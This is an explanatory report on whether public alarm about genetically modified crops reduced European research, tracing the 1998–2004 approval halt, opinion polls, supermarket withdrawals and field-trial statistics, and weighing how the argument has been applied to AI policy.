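# Can public alarm about a technology stifle research? Evidence from genetically modified crops, and what it implies for AI

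## What happened to genetically modified crops in Europe, and what is it said to prove?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Older methods usually do this by inserting a gene from another organism. North American farmers adopted GM crops quickly from the mid-1990s. In Europe the crops met public alarm, which here means widespread concern about a technology's risks, whether or not they are real, as shown in polls, press coverage, protests and refusal to buy. The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM crops for several years, developers ran far fewer outdoor tests, and some companies moved their research elsewhere. Writers on technology policy have since cited the episode as proof that talk of risk stifles research, and have recently applied the argument to artificial intelligence (AI).

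### GM crops and how they reach the market

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes two older laboratory methods for changing a plant's genes. Mutagenesis alters the plant's own genes, for instance with radiation or chemicals, while transgenesis adds a gene from another organism. Transgenesis has been used to make human insulin in microorganisms and to create the crops that Europeans argued about in the 1990s, such as maize with a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain caterpillars. Newer methods, which EU law calls new genomic techniques and most people call gene editing, change a plant's own genes at chosen places. The best known is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, long after the European dispute had begun.

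A trait is a property that genetic modification gives a crop. Input traits help the farmer, for example by making the crop resist a pest or survive a weedkiller sprayed on the field. Quality traits help the processor or the consumer, for example by improving a crop's oil or making a tomato keep longer. Early GM crops had mostly input traits, so when shoppers first encountered GM food, its benefits went largely to farmers and seed companies.

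Researchers start work on a new crop in the laboratory, where they choose a gene, insert it into plant cells and regrow whole plants from those cells. Many of these plants are useless because the gene landed in a bad place or does too little. The team moves a few to a greenhouse to check over several generations that they pass the trait on and otherwise grow normally. A greenhouse has no storms and few pests, so the crop eventually needs a field trial, which is an outdoor test planting. In the EU, a field trial requires official consent, which the developer applies for by filing a notification.

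If the trials go well, the developer assembles safety data and applies for approval to sell the crop. In the EU, member governments vote on the application after a scientific risk assessment. Permission to import a crop is separate from permission to grow it. An approved crop still needs willing farmers, food manufacturers and supermarkets. A GM crop in Europe therefore faced several veto points in a row, meaning stages at which one body can stop a product.

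A company pays for laboratory work in the hope of selling a product many years later. If it expects the product to be rejected, it has a reason not to fund the research, even though no rule forbids it. This is a chilling effect, which is a fall in research that results from expected rejection, delay or hostility and goes beyond what the rules forbid.

Notifications are the usual measure of trial activity because the Joint Research Centre, the EU's in-house science service, keeps a database of them. The European Commission (2008) used the database to compare the GM crops that developers had tested with a forecast from 2003. The database is convenient but gives a limited picture of GM crop development. A notification does not record what a company spends or how many scientists it employs, and a laboratory that never takes its plants outdoors does not file any.

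Scientists spliced genes into bacteria in 1973 and had made a transgenic plant by 1982, according to *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay on the protests against GM crops. The first commercial GM crops followed in the mid-1990s and reached Europe in 1996. From about 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, although no law forbade it, a period known as the de facto moratorium. By March 2003 the European Commission was reporting that large companies had moved research, field trials and the marketing of new GM crops out of the EU. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a separate law for gene-edited plants in its resolution *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke in *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing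 in plants* (2026).

### Who makes the claim

Philippe Busquin, the European commissioner for research, made the claim twice in March 2003, in Commission statements that Times Higher Education published. On 5 March he pointed to a 76% fall in field-trial notifications between 1998 and 2001, and said that unless Europe reacted it would be "dependent on technology developed elsewhere in the world within the next ten years" (*Commission calls on EU Member States to intensify efforts in life sciences*, 2003). Nine days later, when the Commission published an opinion poll on biotechnology, he said an "increasingly sceptic climate" was scaring companies and research centres away (*Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*, 2003).

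Busquin was also arguing for the Commission's new legislation, which in his view had dealt with the legitimate concerns and left "no ground for unjustified fears and prejudice". CORDIS, the EU's research news service, went further when it reported his remarks. In *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*, it attributed the companies' departure to citizens' unjustified fears and prejudice.

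The best-documented use of the argument in AI policy is by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours light regulation. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the principle that people proposing a possibly harmful technology should have to prove it safe, and presents bans on GM organisms as an example of the harm such caution does. In *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020), Robert Atkinson of ITIF wrote about public discussion of AI rather than regulation. He was replying to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. He argued that giving credence to unwarranted fears about AI limits public support, discourages investment in AI research, development and adoption, and slows innovation.

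Atkinson's 2020 piece does not mention GM crops or measure the lost investment. The link he gives at that point leads to a 2016 ITIF item in which "alarmists" about AI win the think tank's annual Luddite Award, so the piece proposes a mechanism without giving evidence for it. When chatbots spread, ITIF returned to the theme in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), advising policymakers to delay new laws on generative AI until the panic had passed.

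*The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that opposition to genetic engineering slowed useful innovations in agriculture and that "AI risks following the same path". City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) doesn't discuss crops, but argues more generally that predictions of doom are wrong and are making it hard to advance important technology.

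Some people who want AI development to pause find hope in the same history. *Go Mobilize* came out of a summer research project and is based on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. It credits protesters with bringing about the European moratorium against a rich and well-organised industry, and asks whether protest could also produce a US-led pause in AI. It concludes that this would be hard in the short run, mainly because the protesters lack political allies. *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a world-changing technology, American-funded and feared by some as a route to catastrophe, in terms that would fit either GM crops or AI. Enthusiasts and opponents of AI disagree about whether Europe's example should be avoided or copied, but both tend to assume that the alarm worked.

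### Four claims that need separate tests

"Alarm stifles research" packs several claims together, and a person could accept one and reject the rest:

- The regional claim: research on GM crops fell in Europe, where the alarm was.
- The worldwide claim: research on GM crops fell in the world as a whole.
- The value claim: the research that did not happen would have produced something worth having.
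- The causal claim: public alarm, and not something else, brought about the fall.

The obvious evidence for the regional claim is a drop in Europe, after alarm rises, in some count such as notifications, research budgets, scientists employed, patents or published papers. If all of these fell together, the claim would be hard to deny. If notifications collapsed while laboratories kept their staff and went on publishing, the evidence would support only the narrower conclusion that Europeans had largely stopped testing GM crops outdoors. The starting year also matters, because a fall from a record year looks steeper than a fall from the average of the years before it.

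European figures alone cannot show whether research fell worldwide. That also requires figures from the Americas and Asia, because growth there may have made up for Europe's decline. *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin* (Carstens, 2003) quotes Adeline Farrelly, spokeswoman for the biotechnology trade association EuropaBio, who said in an interview that most of the big companies would do the research anyway: "they'll just do it somewhere else". Busquin's warning that Europe could come to depend on technology developed elsewhere also assumes that somebody elsewhere will develop it. He was describing research flight, the move of research staff, sites or spending to another country, rather than a worldwide fall. A worldwide fall could still have happened, for instance if developers abroad gave up crops that they had hoped to sell to Europeans.

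The claim that valuable crops were lost needs examples of crops that worked in trials, that developers dropped for reasons other than performance, and that no rival firm or conventional breeder replaced. It counts against the claim if similar crops also failed to find buyers in countries where few people objected. Many experimental crops never reach a shop in any country, so a list of cancelled projects doesn't by itself show that anything valuable was lost.

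If public alarm caused the fall in research, the alarm should have come first, and the fall should have been deeper in the countries and branches of research that had more of it. The poll of March 2003 found that Europeans strongly supported medical biotechnology but opposed GM food, so medical research should have held up while crop research declined. Erkki Liikanen, the commissioner for enterprise, complicated that comparison in the same statement that carried Busquin's first warning. In the text printed by Times Higher Education, he said that practically the whole European biotechnology industry was in difficulty because investors had lost confidence in knowledge-based industries, and he counted small medical firms among those short of money.

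The unclear legal situation is another possible cause of the fall in trials. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that researchers who surveyed developers for the Commission concluded it was the main one. Whether that refutes the claim that public alarm caused the fall depends on why the law was unclear. If governments held up approvals because their voters were worried, then alarm reduced research through the law. If the law would have been unclear anyway, for example because a directive was badly drafted, then alarm explains much less of the fall.

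### Research, products and use

Much of the public argument fails to distinguish between research, product development and adoption. Research is finding out what a gene does or how to move it. Product development is turning the findings into a variety that a company can sell, and many field trials are part of this stage. Adoption is farmers planting the crop and shoppers buying it.

The starkest European figures are for adoption. According to *Go Mobilize*, Europe grew roughly 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year around 2018, while the United States grew more than 70 million. This gap doesn't show that research declined, since European laboratories could have employed many plant geneticists even while farmers planted few GM crops.

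A 2019 ITIF report attributed the same kind of harm to GM bans: higher food prices, emissions from forest cleared for farmland, deaths from malnourishment in African countries that delayed approval, and lost income for small African farmers. All of these follow from people not growing or not buying crops that already existed, so none of them is evidence about research. In its discussion of AI, however, the report lists slower development, less innovation and less adoption as separate harms.

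A fall in one need not mean a fall in the others. A country that buys all its seed abroad has adoption without research, which is close to the dependence that Busquin feared. Another country may train excellent geneticists but keep GM crops out of its fields. For AI, Reason cites school districts that banned AI tools, some of which later reversed the decision. Such a ban reduces the use of a model but doesn't stop the company that built it from starting on the next one. Sales do pay for a good deal of research, so a long refusal to buy can eventually reduce research too, though buyers elsewhere may make up the difference.

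Whether research fell is a question of fact, but saying that alarm "stifled" it implies that the research should have continued. People who think a technology is dangerous may count the same fall as a success. Some Norwegian scholars wrote that Europe's restrictions on early GM crops had "arguably served European communities well", a judgement that Genetic Literacy Project's *Responsible research and innovation* (2023) quotes in order to attack it. On AI, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest if losing control of such a system would do enough harm. It lists rising public concern as one sign that a moratorium is becoming more feasible. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) argues that the idea that regulation hinders innovation sets up a false choice between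 governance and progress.

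## How did public alarm become a halt on approvals?

Among Europeans with a settled opinion of GM food, most supported it in the autumn of 1996 and most opposed it by the end of 1999. By then, every British supermarket chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and the EU had not approved a new GM crop for more than a year. Public alarm had led retailers to stop buying GM ingredients and governments to stop voting for approvals.

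### Mad cow disease, GM soya and Dolly

In 1995 a group at Lancaster University predicted that the public would eventually resist GM food, according to the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, a British social-science programme. The group then helped to organise three meetings with regulators, companies and environmentalists, none of whom turned out to have confidence in the regulation of GM organisms.

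In March 1996 the British government, which had told people for years that beef was safe, conceded that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably spread to humans and killed some of them. BSE was unrelated to genetic modification, but officials who had been wrong about beef were now vouching for genetically modified food, which was unfamiliar to the public. The French had their own reasons for distrust. Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, lists HIV-contaminated blood and asbestos alongside BSE as scandals that led people to think companies and authorities would disregard a health risk to protect their interests.

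On 3 April 1996, two weeks after the BSE announcement, the EU approved imports of a Monsanto soybean that survives the weedkiller glyphosate, according to the European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004). The first shipments arrived late that year. American exporters mixed GM and ordinary beans, many processed foods contain soya, and EU law did not yet require a label, so shoppers could not easily avoid the new beans. In *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, the social psychologist Gaskell (2000) judged this denial of choice to be the crucial concern about GM food.

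In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. One British headline celebrated a world first, but Gaskell recounts that within a day newspapers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days they were writing about eugenics and designer babies. He thinks such coverage has a lasting effect on how people picture a whole field of science, though he doubts that readers simply absorb what they read.

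Campaigners made good use of the public's alarm. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and many smaller groups sent politicians warnings, petitions and standard letters, brought lawsuits and held demonstrations. In some places protesters tore up trial plots. Bonny points out that the groups believed in the cause but also gained from it, and that the campaign against GM crops helped to rescue Greenpeace's French branch from serious financial trouble.

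These trigger events probably hastened a decline that had already begun. Pollsters had asked since 1991 whether biotechnology would improve life over the next 20 years. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) subtracts the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists among people with an opinion. Britain's score fell from 53 in 1991 to 26 in late 1996 and 5 in 1999, so more than half of the fall came before the public had heard of Dolly. In Germany and the Netherlands the steepest drop came between 1991 and 1993, years before BSE became a scandal across Europe.

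### How far opinion moved

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about GM food at either end of the critical years, in October and November 1996 (CORDIS, *Europeans and modern biotechnology*) and in November and December 1999 (GESIS, *Eurobarometer 52.1*). Both polls asked whether it was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell's group counted people as opponents if they found it useless, risky, immoral and not worth encouraging, and as supporters if they found it useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they also thought it risky.

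On this measure, opposition in the EU rose from 39% to 53% between 1996 and 1999. It rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 53% in Britain. (The published table gives 53% for Britain, though some retellings say 51%.) In Austria and Sweden, where most people were already opposed in 1996, it changed by one point.

These percentages cover only what the researchers call the decided public, the roughly half of the sample who answered all four questions in one of the common patterns, though they are often quoted as if they described all Europeans. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. More of the lost support therefore went into mixed or missing answers than into outright opposition. The British pollster MORI also found an early fall in support, from 31% in 1996 to 22% in 1998 (*GM Food Opposition Continues*).

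In 1999, as in the poll published in 2003, Europeans favoured medical biotechnology, opposed GM food and were on average neutral about GM crops. Gaskell concluded that the wider public cared more about food safety and choice than about the environmental risks activists stressed.

The timing of the polls limits what they can show. The first came half a year after the BSE announcement and still found more supporters than opponents, so BSE by itself had not turned the public against GM food. The second came after supermarkets had withdrawn GM products and governments had declared a halt, so those decisions may have caused some of the rise in opposition. When Gaskell's team ran focus groups in Britain, people took the supermarkets' withdrawal as confirmation that they had been eating something unsafe for years without being told.

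### The supermarkets withdraw

The retreat began with a small British chain, the frozen-food retailer Iceland, which announced in March 1998 that its own-brand food would be free of GM ingredients by 1 May. Its founder later wrote that this was "very much my personal decision", in a piece that the campaign site GMWatch reposted as *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding of the potential risks"*. Gaskell notes that the chain's chief executive was a member of Greenpeace. The British government was not pushing for the change. Farmers Weekly's *Iceland non-GM stance 'anti-British'* (1999) reported that, according to Iceland's technical manager, civil servants had warned the company its policy would damage the national interest.

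Bigger supermarket chains hesitated. In one week of the dispute, The Independent reported that Asda was working to remove GM ingredients from its own brands, while Safeway would still sell GM products that had regulatory approval and offered "tangible benefits" to consumers. Tesco, the largest chain, gave way in April 1999. It said it accepted the scientific case for the products' safety, but took them off the shelves and set up a task force with Greenpeace, according to an article carried by IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy.

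Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, use own-brand goods to explain why a company would drop a product it thought safe. These goods carry the supermarket's name, so if one frightens customers, the supermarket takes the blame and can't pass it on to a manufacturer. Labels made matters worse for GM ingredients. Retailers began labelling them voluntarily in 1998, then changed their recipes to avoid needing the label.

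Shops could drop GM food even when few customers had complained. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded that it drop GM food. When the lords asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?*, but fewer still positively wanted it. A shop with customers like these loses almost nothing by dropping the product. British shops had sold a clearly labelled GM tomato purée for about 18% less than the ordinary kind, yet they did not reorder it when the stock ran out during the controversy.

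Withdrawal then spread across borders through supply chains. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, France's Carrefour and chains from Belgium, Italy, Ireland and Switzerland formed a consortium to obtain non-GM grain. German retailers told French farmers they would not buy GM maize. French companies owned or partly owned three of Spain's largest chains and applied their non-GM policy there, although Spaniards were among the Europeans most favourable to GM food. Manufacturers followed with more reservations. Nestlé promised to exclude GM ingredients where the public demanded it. Unilever dropped them from its European production in 2000 but said it would keep researching genetic modification.

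The European market had closed to GM ingredients in supermarket food, but much less so to GM animal feed. This was a large exception, because most soya and maize goes to livestock. Levidow and Bijman found that non-GM feed had become established mainly in Britain and France.

### How a minority of governments stopped approvals

The political halt depended on the details of Directive 90/220/EEC, the EU law of 1990 on releasing GM organisms into the environment. The WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the report of a World Trade Organization panel, includes Canada's account of how an application was supposed to proceed:

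1. A company applied to the authority of one member state, which assessed the product and, if satisfied, sent the file to the European Commission and the other governments.
2. If nobody objected, that first state gave its consent and the company could sell the product throughout the EU.
3. If any government objected, the Commission usually asked a scientific committee for an opinion. It then put a draft decision to a regulatory committee of national representatives.
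4. If the representatives did not support the draft, the Commission had to send it "without delay" to the Council, where national ministers vote.
5. The Council could adopt or reject the draft by a qualified majority. If it did neither within three months, the Commission had to adopt the draft itself.

A single objection sent an application to a vote, and in the 1990s at least one government objected to every application for a farm crop (Menrad 2004, *The regulatory regime and its impact on innovation activities in agro-food biotechnology*). The 15 member states held 87 weighted votes between them, and 62 were needed for a qualified majority, so governments with 26 could block it.

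In June 1999 five governments undertook to have new authorisations suspended until the Commission produced rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Their reasons, given in the *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999), included the need to "restore public and market confidence". The five had 30 votes, which left the other ten governments with 57, five short of a qualified majority. Seven more governments signed a milder declaration, which opened by mentioning "increasing public concern". They promised to authorise no product until it had been shown not to harm health or the environment. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text.

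The table shows these positions alongside the votes and the polls. Opposition is the share of people with an opinion who were opposed, calculated from the support levels that Gaskell and colleagues list.

| Country | Declaration of June 1999 | Council votes | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed to GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Suspend approvals | 5 | 51% | 81% |
| Luxembourg | Suspend approvals | 2 | 44% | 70% |
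| Denmark | Suspend approvals | 3 | 57% | 65% |
| France | Suspend approvals | 10 | 46% | 65% |
| Italy | Suspend approvals | 10 | 39% | 51% |
| Austria | Precaution | 4 | 69% | 70% |
| Sweden | Precaution | 4 | 58% | 59% |
| Belgium | Precaution | 5 | 28% | 53% |
| Germany | Precaution | 10 | 44% | 51% |
| Finland | Precaution | 3 | 23% | 31% |
| Spain | Precaution | 8 | 20% | 30% |
| Netherlands | Precaution | 5 | 22% | 25% |
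| Britain | Neither | 10 | 33% | 53% |
| Portugal | Neither | 5 | 28% | 45% |
| Ireland | Neither | 3 | 27% | 44% |

The 1996 column is more useful for judging cause because that poll came before the declarations. Opposition then averaged 47% across the five blocking countries, 38% across the seven cautious ones and 29% across the three that signed nothing. Governments with more worried voters generally took a harder line. But 15 countries make a small sample, and some don't fit the pattern. Austria, for example, had the most hostile public in 1996 but signed the milder text.

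The EU approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy on 23 January 1997 over some governments' objections. Austria banned it on 14 February, before Dolly the cloned sheep was in the news, and Luxembourg followed in March. Both used a safeguard clause that let a state provisionally ban an approved product it had good reason to think dangerous. Governments invoked the clause nine times up to 2001. Each time the EU's scientific committees found no new evidence that would justify overturning the approval, and in January 2004 the European Commission was still telling the states to lift their bans.

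The halt on approvals also began before ministers announced it as policy in June 1999. The last GM farm crops to be approved were an oilseed rape and three kinds of maize, on 22 April 1998. The last GM products of any kind were two carnations, approved that October. In May, June and July 1998 the EU's scientists gave favourable opinions on another oilseed rape, a fodder beet and two kinds of cotton, but none of the four had been approved by June 1999.

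Five governments had enough votes to deny an approval its majority, but not the 62 needed to reject it. If the Council deadlocked, the Commission was supposed to approve the application after three months under the directive. Canada complained that the Commission never sent the blocked files to the Council, although the law required it to. Canada was a party to the dispute, but later events support its reading of the procedure. On 8 December 2003 national officials failed to reach a qualified majority on a GM sweet maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. This time the Commission referred the application to the Council, the ministers also deadlocked, and the Commission approved the maize in May 2004. The blocking states could halt approvals only while the Commission was unwilling to overrule them, which it was for about five years.

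Even during the halt, a simplified procedure let companies sell processed foods, such as oils, from GM plants if the foods were substantially equivalent to ordinary ones. They used it to introduce three GM rapeseed oils in 1999 and 2000 and two GM cottonseed oils in December 2002.

### What came after the moratorium

In 2001, Directive 2001/18/EC replaced the 1990 directive with the stricter law that the governments blocking approvals had asked for. It limited each approval to ten years, after which the company had to apply for renewal, and required companies to monitor crops already on sale for unexpected effects. It also aimed to phase out certain antibiotic-resistance genes, which scientists had used as markers to find the plant cells that had taken up a new gene.

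Rules on labelling and traceability followed in 2003. Before then, a food needed a label only if a laboratory could detect modified DNA or protein in it. The new rules applied to anything made from a GM crop, including refined soya oil in which no trace remains, so companies had to keep records along the whole supply chain. Accidental traces of an approved GM crop needed no label if they made up 0.9% or less. For a crop that EU scientists had assessed favourably but the EU had not yet approved, Menrad gives the limit as 0.5%. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label, even though animal feed was the largest use of GM soya.

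The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large growers of GM crops, challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. According to a WTO summary (2006), the panel found that there had been one from June 1999 until the panel's creation in August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. On the moratorium itself, the complainants won only on delay, as the panel did not uphold their claims that the EU had acted without scientific evidence or had discriminated against foreign producers. The panel did not rule that GM crops were safe, and it had no power to make supermarkets stock them.

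In 2015, the EU wrote national vetoes into law. Directive (EU) 2015/412 lets a member state forbid the growing of an EU-approved GM crop on its territory for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. The state doesn't have to show that the crop is dangerous, which the scientists had said the earlier bans failed to do. Within months, seventeen governments had used the new right for their whole territory, and Belgium and Britain for some of their regions. The opt-out covers cultivation but not imports.

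### Why the United States went the other way

American shoppers were eating the same soya and maize in the same years, mostly without labels, but the United States did not halt approvals. Some scholarly explanations of this difference account for the public's alarm, and others for its effect on policy.

The political scientist David Vogel has argued that regulatory failures such as BSE destroyed Europeans' trust in their authorities at a time when Americans had suffered nothing similar. Europeans objected to GM food much more than to GM crops in the field, which fits his argument. More food scares followed during the dispute, including the Belgian dioxin scandal described in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Genetically Modified Food Debate*. But in late 1996 the British, at the centre of the BSE crisis, were less opposed to GM food than the European average. Opposition later rose most steeply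 in Greece, and Gaskell suspects that an intensive national campaign and supermarket boycotts were the cause. Food scares seem to have made Europeans more receptive to alarm about GM food, while campaigns and press coverage seem to explain much of the remaining opposition.

The early crops' lack of benefits for consumers explains much of the public reaction within Europe, where people accepted risks from medical biotechnology because they could see its use. But it is a weak explanation for why Europe and the United States diverged, because American shoppers gained no more from the crops than Europeans did.

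Industry missteps did more to separate the two continents. Rachel Schurman and William Munro's history *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010) describes companies whose managers and scientists saw farmers as their customers and were badly prepared for objections from people further along the food chain. Mixing GM soya with ordinary soya suited American grain traders, but in Europe it turned a question about a new ingredient into a complaint about lack of choice. Companies were then poorly placed to defend themselves. In a 1999 poll that Bonny cites, 38% of Europeans disagreed that companies developing biotechnology products were doing a good job for society, and 30% agreed. Treating consumers better might not have been enough, though. The tomato purée was labelled, cheap and sold beside a non-GM alternative, and shops still dropped it.

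Schurman and Munro also stress how the food business was organised. A few large chains dominated European grocery retailing and competed on reputation, so campaigners who swayed one chain also put pressure on its rivals. In Britain, the chains abandoned GM ingredients within about a year of one another even though the government favoured the technology, which strongly supports this explanation.

The best-supported explanation for how alarm halted approvals is the number of vetoes, though this doesn't explain why people were alarmed. An American developer dealt with federal agencies that treated a GM crop much like a conventional one, whereas a European developer needed a large majority of governments to accept the crop. Alarm in a few countries could therefore stop a crop for the rest, including Spain, where most people with an opinion supported GM food.

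Green environment ministers may have strengthened the blocking group, but they don't explain which countries joined it. In June 1999 France and Italy had Green environment ministers and supplied 20 of the group's 30 votes. Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg also joined, without Greens in government, and Germany and Finland signed the milder declaration although both had Green environment ministers.

The evidence that the halt was meant to protect European farmers is weaker. Canadian growers mixed GM and ordinary canola (a type of oilseed rape), so they lost sales when Europe stopped accepting the mixture, and European farmers might have welcomed that. But the EU kept importing GM soya, which it had approved before the halt, as animal feed. The halt also delayed European developers. The 22 applications pending in January 2004 included products from the German companies Bayer and KWS and a Swedish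 starch potato.

Timing mattered as well. Gaskell points out that by the time Europeans were arguing about the first shipments, American regulators had settled their rules and farmers had planted millions of acres. A halt in the United States would have taken away a crop that farmers already grew, whereas the halt in Europe withheld permission for something that hardly any farmer had tried.

Canada is a rough test of how much public opinion could do alone. In a 2005 comparison, Canadians' views of GM food were closer to Europeans' than to Americans'. Yet Canadian farmers had kept growing GM canola, and Canada had no equivalent of the EU Council, where a few governments could stop approvals for the whole EU.

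## How far did European research fall?

The halt on approvals covered only the sale of new GM crops. Developers could still apply to a member state to run field trials, but applications fell by three quarters between 1998 and 2001, partly recovered, and had almost stopped by the mid-2010s. By 2002 most of the companies in a European Commission survey had cancelled at least one GM project, compared with about a quarter of universities and public institutes. The evidence on laboratory work and scientific papers is thinner and suggests a milder decline.

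### Field trials from 1991 to 2018

Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, went through the EU register one notification at a time. They found 1,687 for GM plants between October 1991 and February 2002. The yearly number climbed through most of the 1990s, peaked in 1998 and then dropped by 76%, to 61 in 2001. The peak was 254, according to GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003), a repost of a news article from the journal Nature Biotechnology. (Busquin's figure of 88 for 2001 includes GM organisms other than plants.)

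The number of notifications in 2001 was 60% below the 1991 to 2001 average of about 153 a year. Menrad describes this as a return to the level of the early 1990s, when GM crops were still new. Notifications fell for all the major crops. Nearly half of the notifications since 1991 had been in France and Italy, two of the countries whose governments asked in June 1999 for approvals to stop.

Later sources extend the series. *GMO field trials in Europe and worldwide*, a literature review, uses data from the same register up to 2007. The trade publication WATTAgNet (2012) gives figures for 2009 and early 2012, and *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) covers the years up to 2018.

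| Period | New notifications in the EU | Compared with 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 | – |
| 2001 | 61 | 76% lower |
| 2002 | 56 | 78% lower |
| 2007 | 111 | 56% lower |
| 2009 | Over 100 | About 60% lower |
| January to May 2012 | 41 | Part of a year |
| 2014 to 2018 | About 10 a year | 96% lower |

The Nature Biotechnology article estimated 33 notifications for 2002, a fall of 87% since 1998, but the later review found 56. The review also puts the peak at 264 in 1997, a year earlier than the article does, possibly because it assigns some notifications to a different year. In both, the steep drop comes after 1998.

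The recovery after 2002 was narrow, and part of it came from the EU's enlargement. Ten countries joined in 2004 and two more in 2007, and these new members received 31 of the 111 notifications in 2007, including 14 in Romania. The 15 older members received about 80, less than a third of their peak. Companies and maize dominated the new trials. Large companies filed about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from universities and other research establishments fell from about half to 15%. Since the total only doubled, research establishments filed fewer notifications in 2007 than in 2003.

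By 2012 few trials were testing anything new. Of the 41 notifications in the first five months of that year, only 10 were for projects to develop plants with new or improved traits, while 27 were for growing plants that developers already had. Thirty of the 41 were in Spain. Ichim dates the second decline from 2010 and puts it at 89% over eight years, which makes it deeper than the first decline, the one Busquin's warnings were about. In each of the last five years of the count, developers filed 8 to 12 notifications for the whole EU.

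### Problems with counting trials

One notification can cover several fields over several years. Up to 2001, notifications ran for an average of 2.6 years, and almost 60% named a single location. Under the 2001 directive, the averages rose to about 3.8 years and 5.8 sites, so the raw count of notifications understates the recovery. Multiplying notifications by their average duration gives about 690 trial-years (one notified trial running for one year) for the 264 notifications of 1997, and about 420 for the 111 of 2007. Trial-years therefore fell by just under 40%, compared with 58% for notifications. This estimate is rough because it applies an average for a whole period to a single year.

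Because trials could last several years, the number of plots shrank more slowly than the number of new notifications. A trial that a developer notified in 1999, for example, could still be running in 2001. But Lheureux and Menrad assumed that every notified trial went ahead as planned. This overstates the number of trials under way, because developers withdrew some notifications and vandals ended many trials early.

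American and European notification counts are not directly comparable, because the American system requires a new notification every year, while a European notification can cover several years. Developers in the United States filed between 900 and 1,100 notifications a year around 2002, about four times the European peak. But if each European notification in 1998 covered 2.6 years of work, the 254 filed that year represent about 660 trial-years, which is much closer to the American level. On the same assumption, the 61 filed in 2001 represent about 160. Even this comparison is approximate, because the two registers collect their data differently.

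The direction of the two trends is clearer than the size of the gap. The American count was still below its peak in 1998. It reached 1,141 in 2002, then fell 24% to 867 by 2007. From 2004 to 2007 the European count rose while the American one declined slowly. The first European decline was therefore not part of a general retreat from outdoor trials, at least among the two largest groups of developers with long records.

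Large companies filed 65% of the European field-trial notifications between 1991 and 2001. Public research institutes filed 12%, small and medium-sized firms 6% and universities 4%. The count therefore mainly reflects big companies testing crops they hoped to sell, and is a poor measure of university research. It responds quickly to changes in commercial prospects, because field trials are long and expensive and a company can postpone them while continuing its laboratory work.

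News reports soon confused field trials with research projects. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003), a Brussels news item, said that the number of GM research projects in the EU had dropped by around 80% since 1998. The study behind it had found a drop of that size in field trials. A reader of the news item would conclude that four fifths of European research on GM organisms had disappeared, but nobody had measured that.

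### The Commission's survey of 2002

The same study included a survey that came closer to measuring research itself. Karine Lheureux and six colleagues, including Menrad, published it in 2003. They worked at the EU's Joint Research Centre, the Fraunhofer Institute in Karlsruhe and Hohenheim University. Their main purpose was to forecast. Scott explains in *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials* that the Commission wanted to know which GM plants were most likely to reach the market in the next decade.

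The team surveyed organisations by questionnaire and personal interview between February and April 2002. One question was whether they had cancelled any research and development projects on GM organisms in the previous four years. Menrad gives the results for 165 respondents. The numbers of organisations in the third column are calculated from the percentages.

| Type of organisation | Respondents | Had cancelled a project | Share |
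|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 28 | 19 | 67.5% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 33 | 18 | 54.5% |
| University institutes | 44 | 11 | 25.0% |
| Public research institutes | 37 | 8 | 21.6% |
| All respondents, including other organisations | 165 | 64 | 38.8% |

(Nineteen out of 28 is 67.9%, so the published 67.5% is probably a slip.)

The 61% that newspapers quoted combines the two groups of companies, in which 37 of 61 firms (60.7%) had cancelled a project. Combining universities with public institutes gives 19 of 81, or 23%. The European Commission's *Life sciences and biotechnology* (2003) reported both combined figures to the European Parliament and the member governments.

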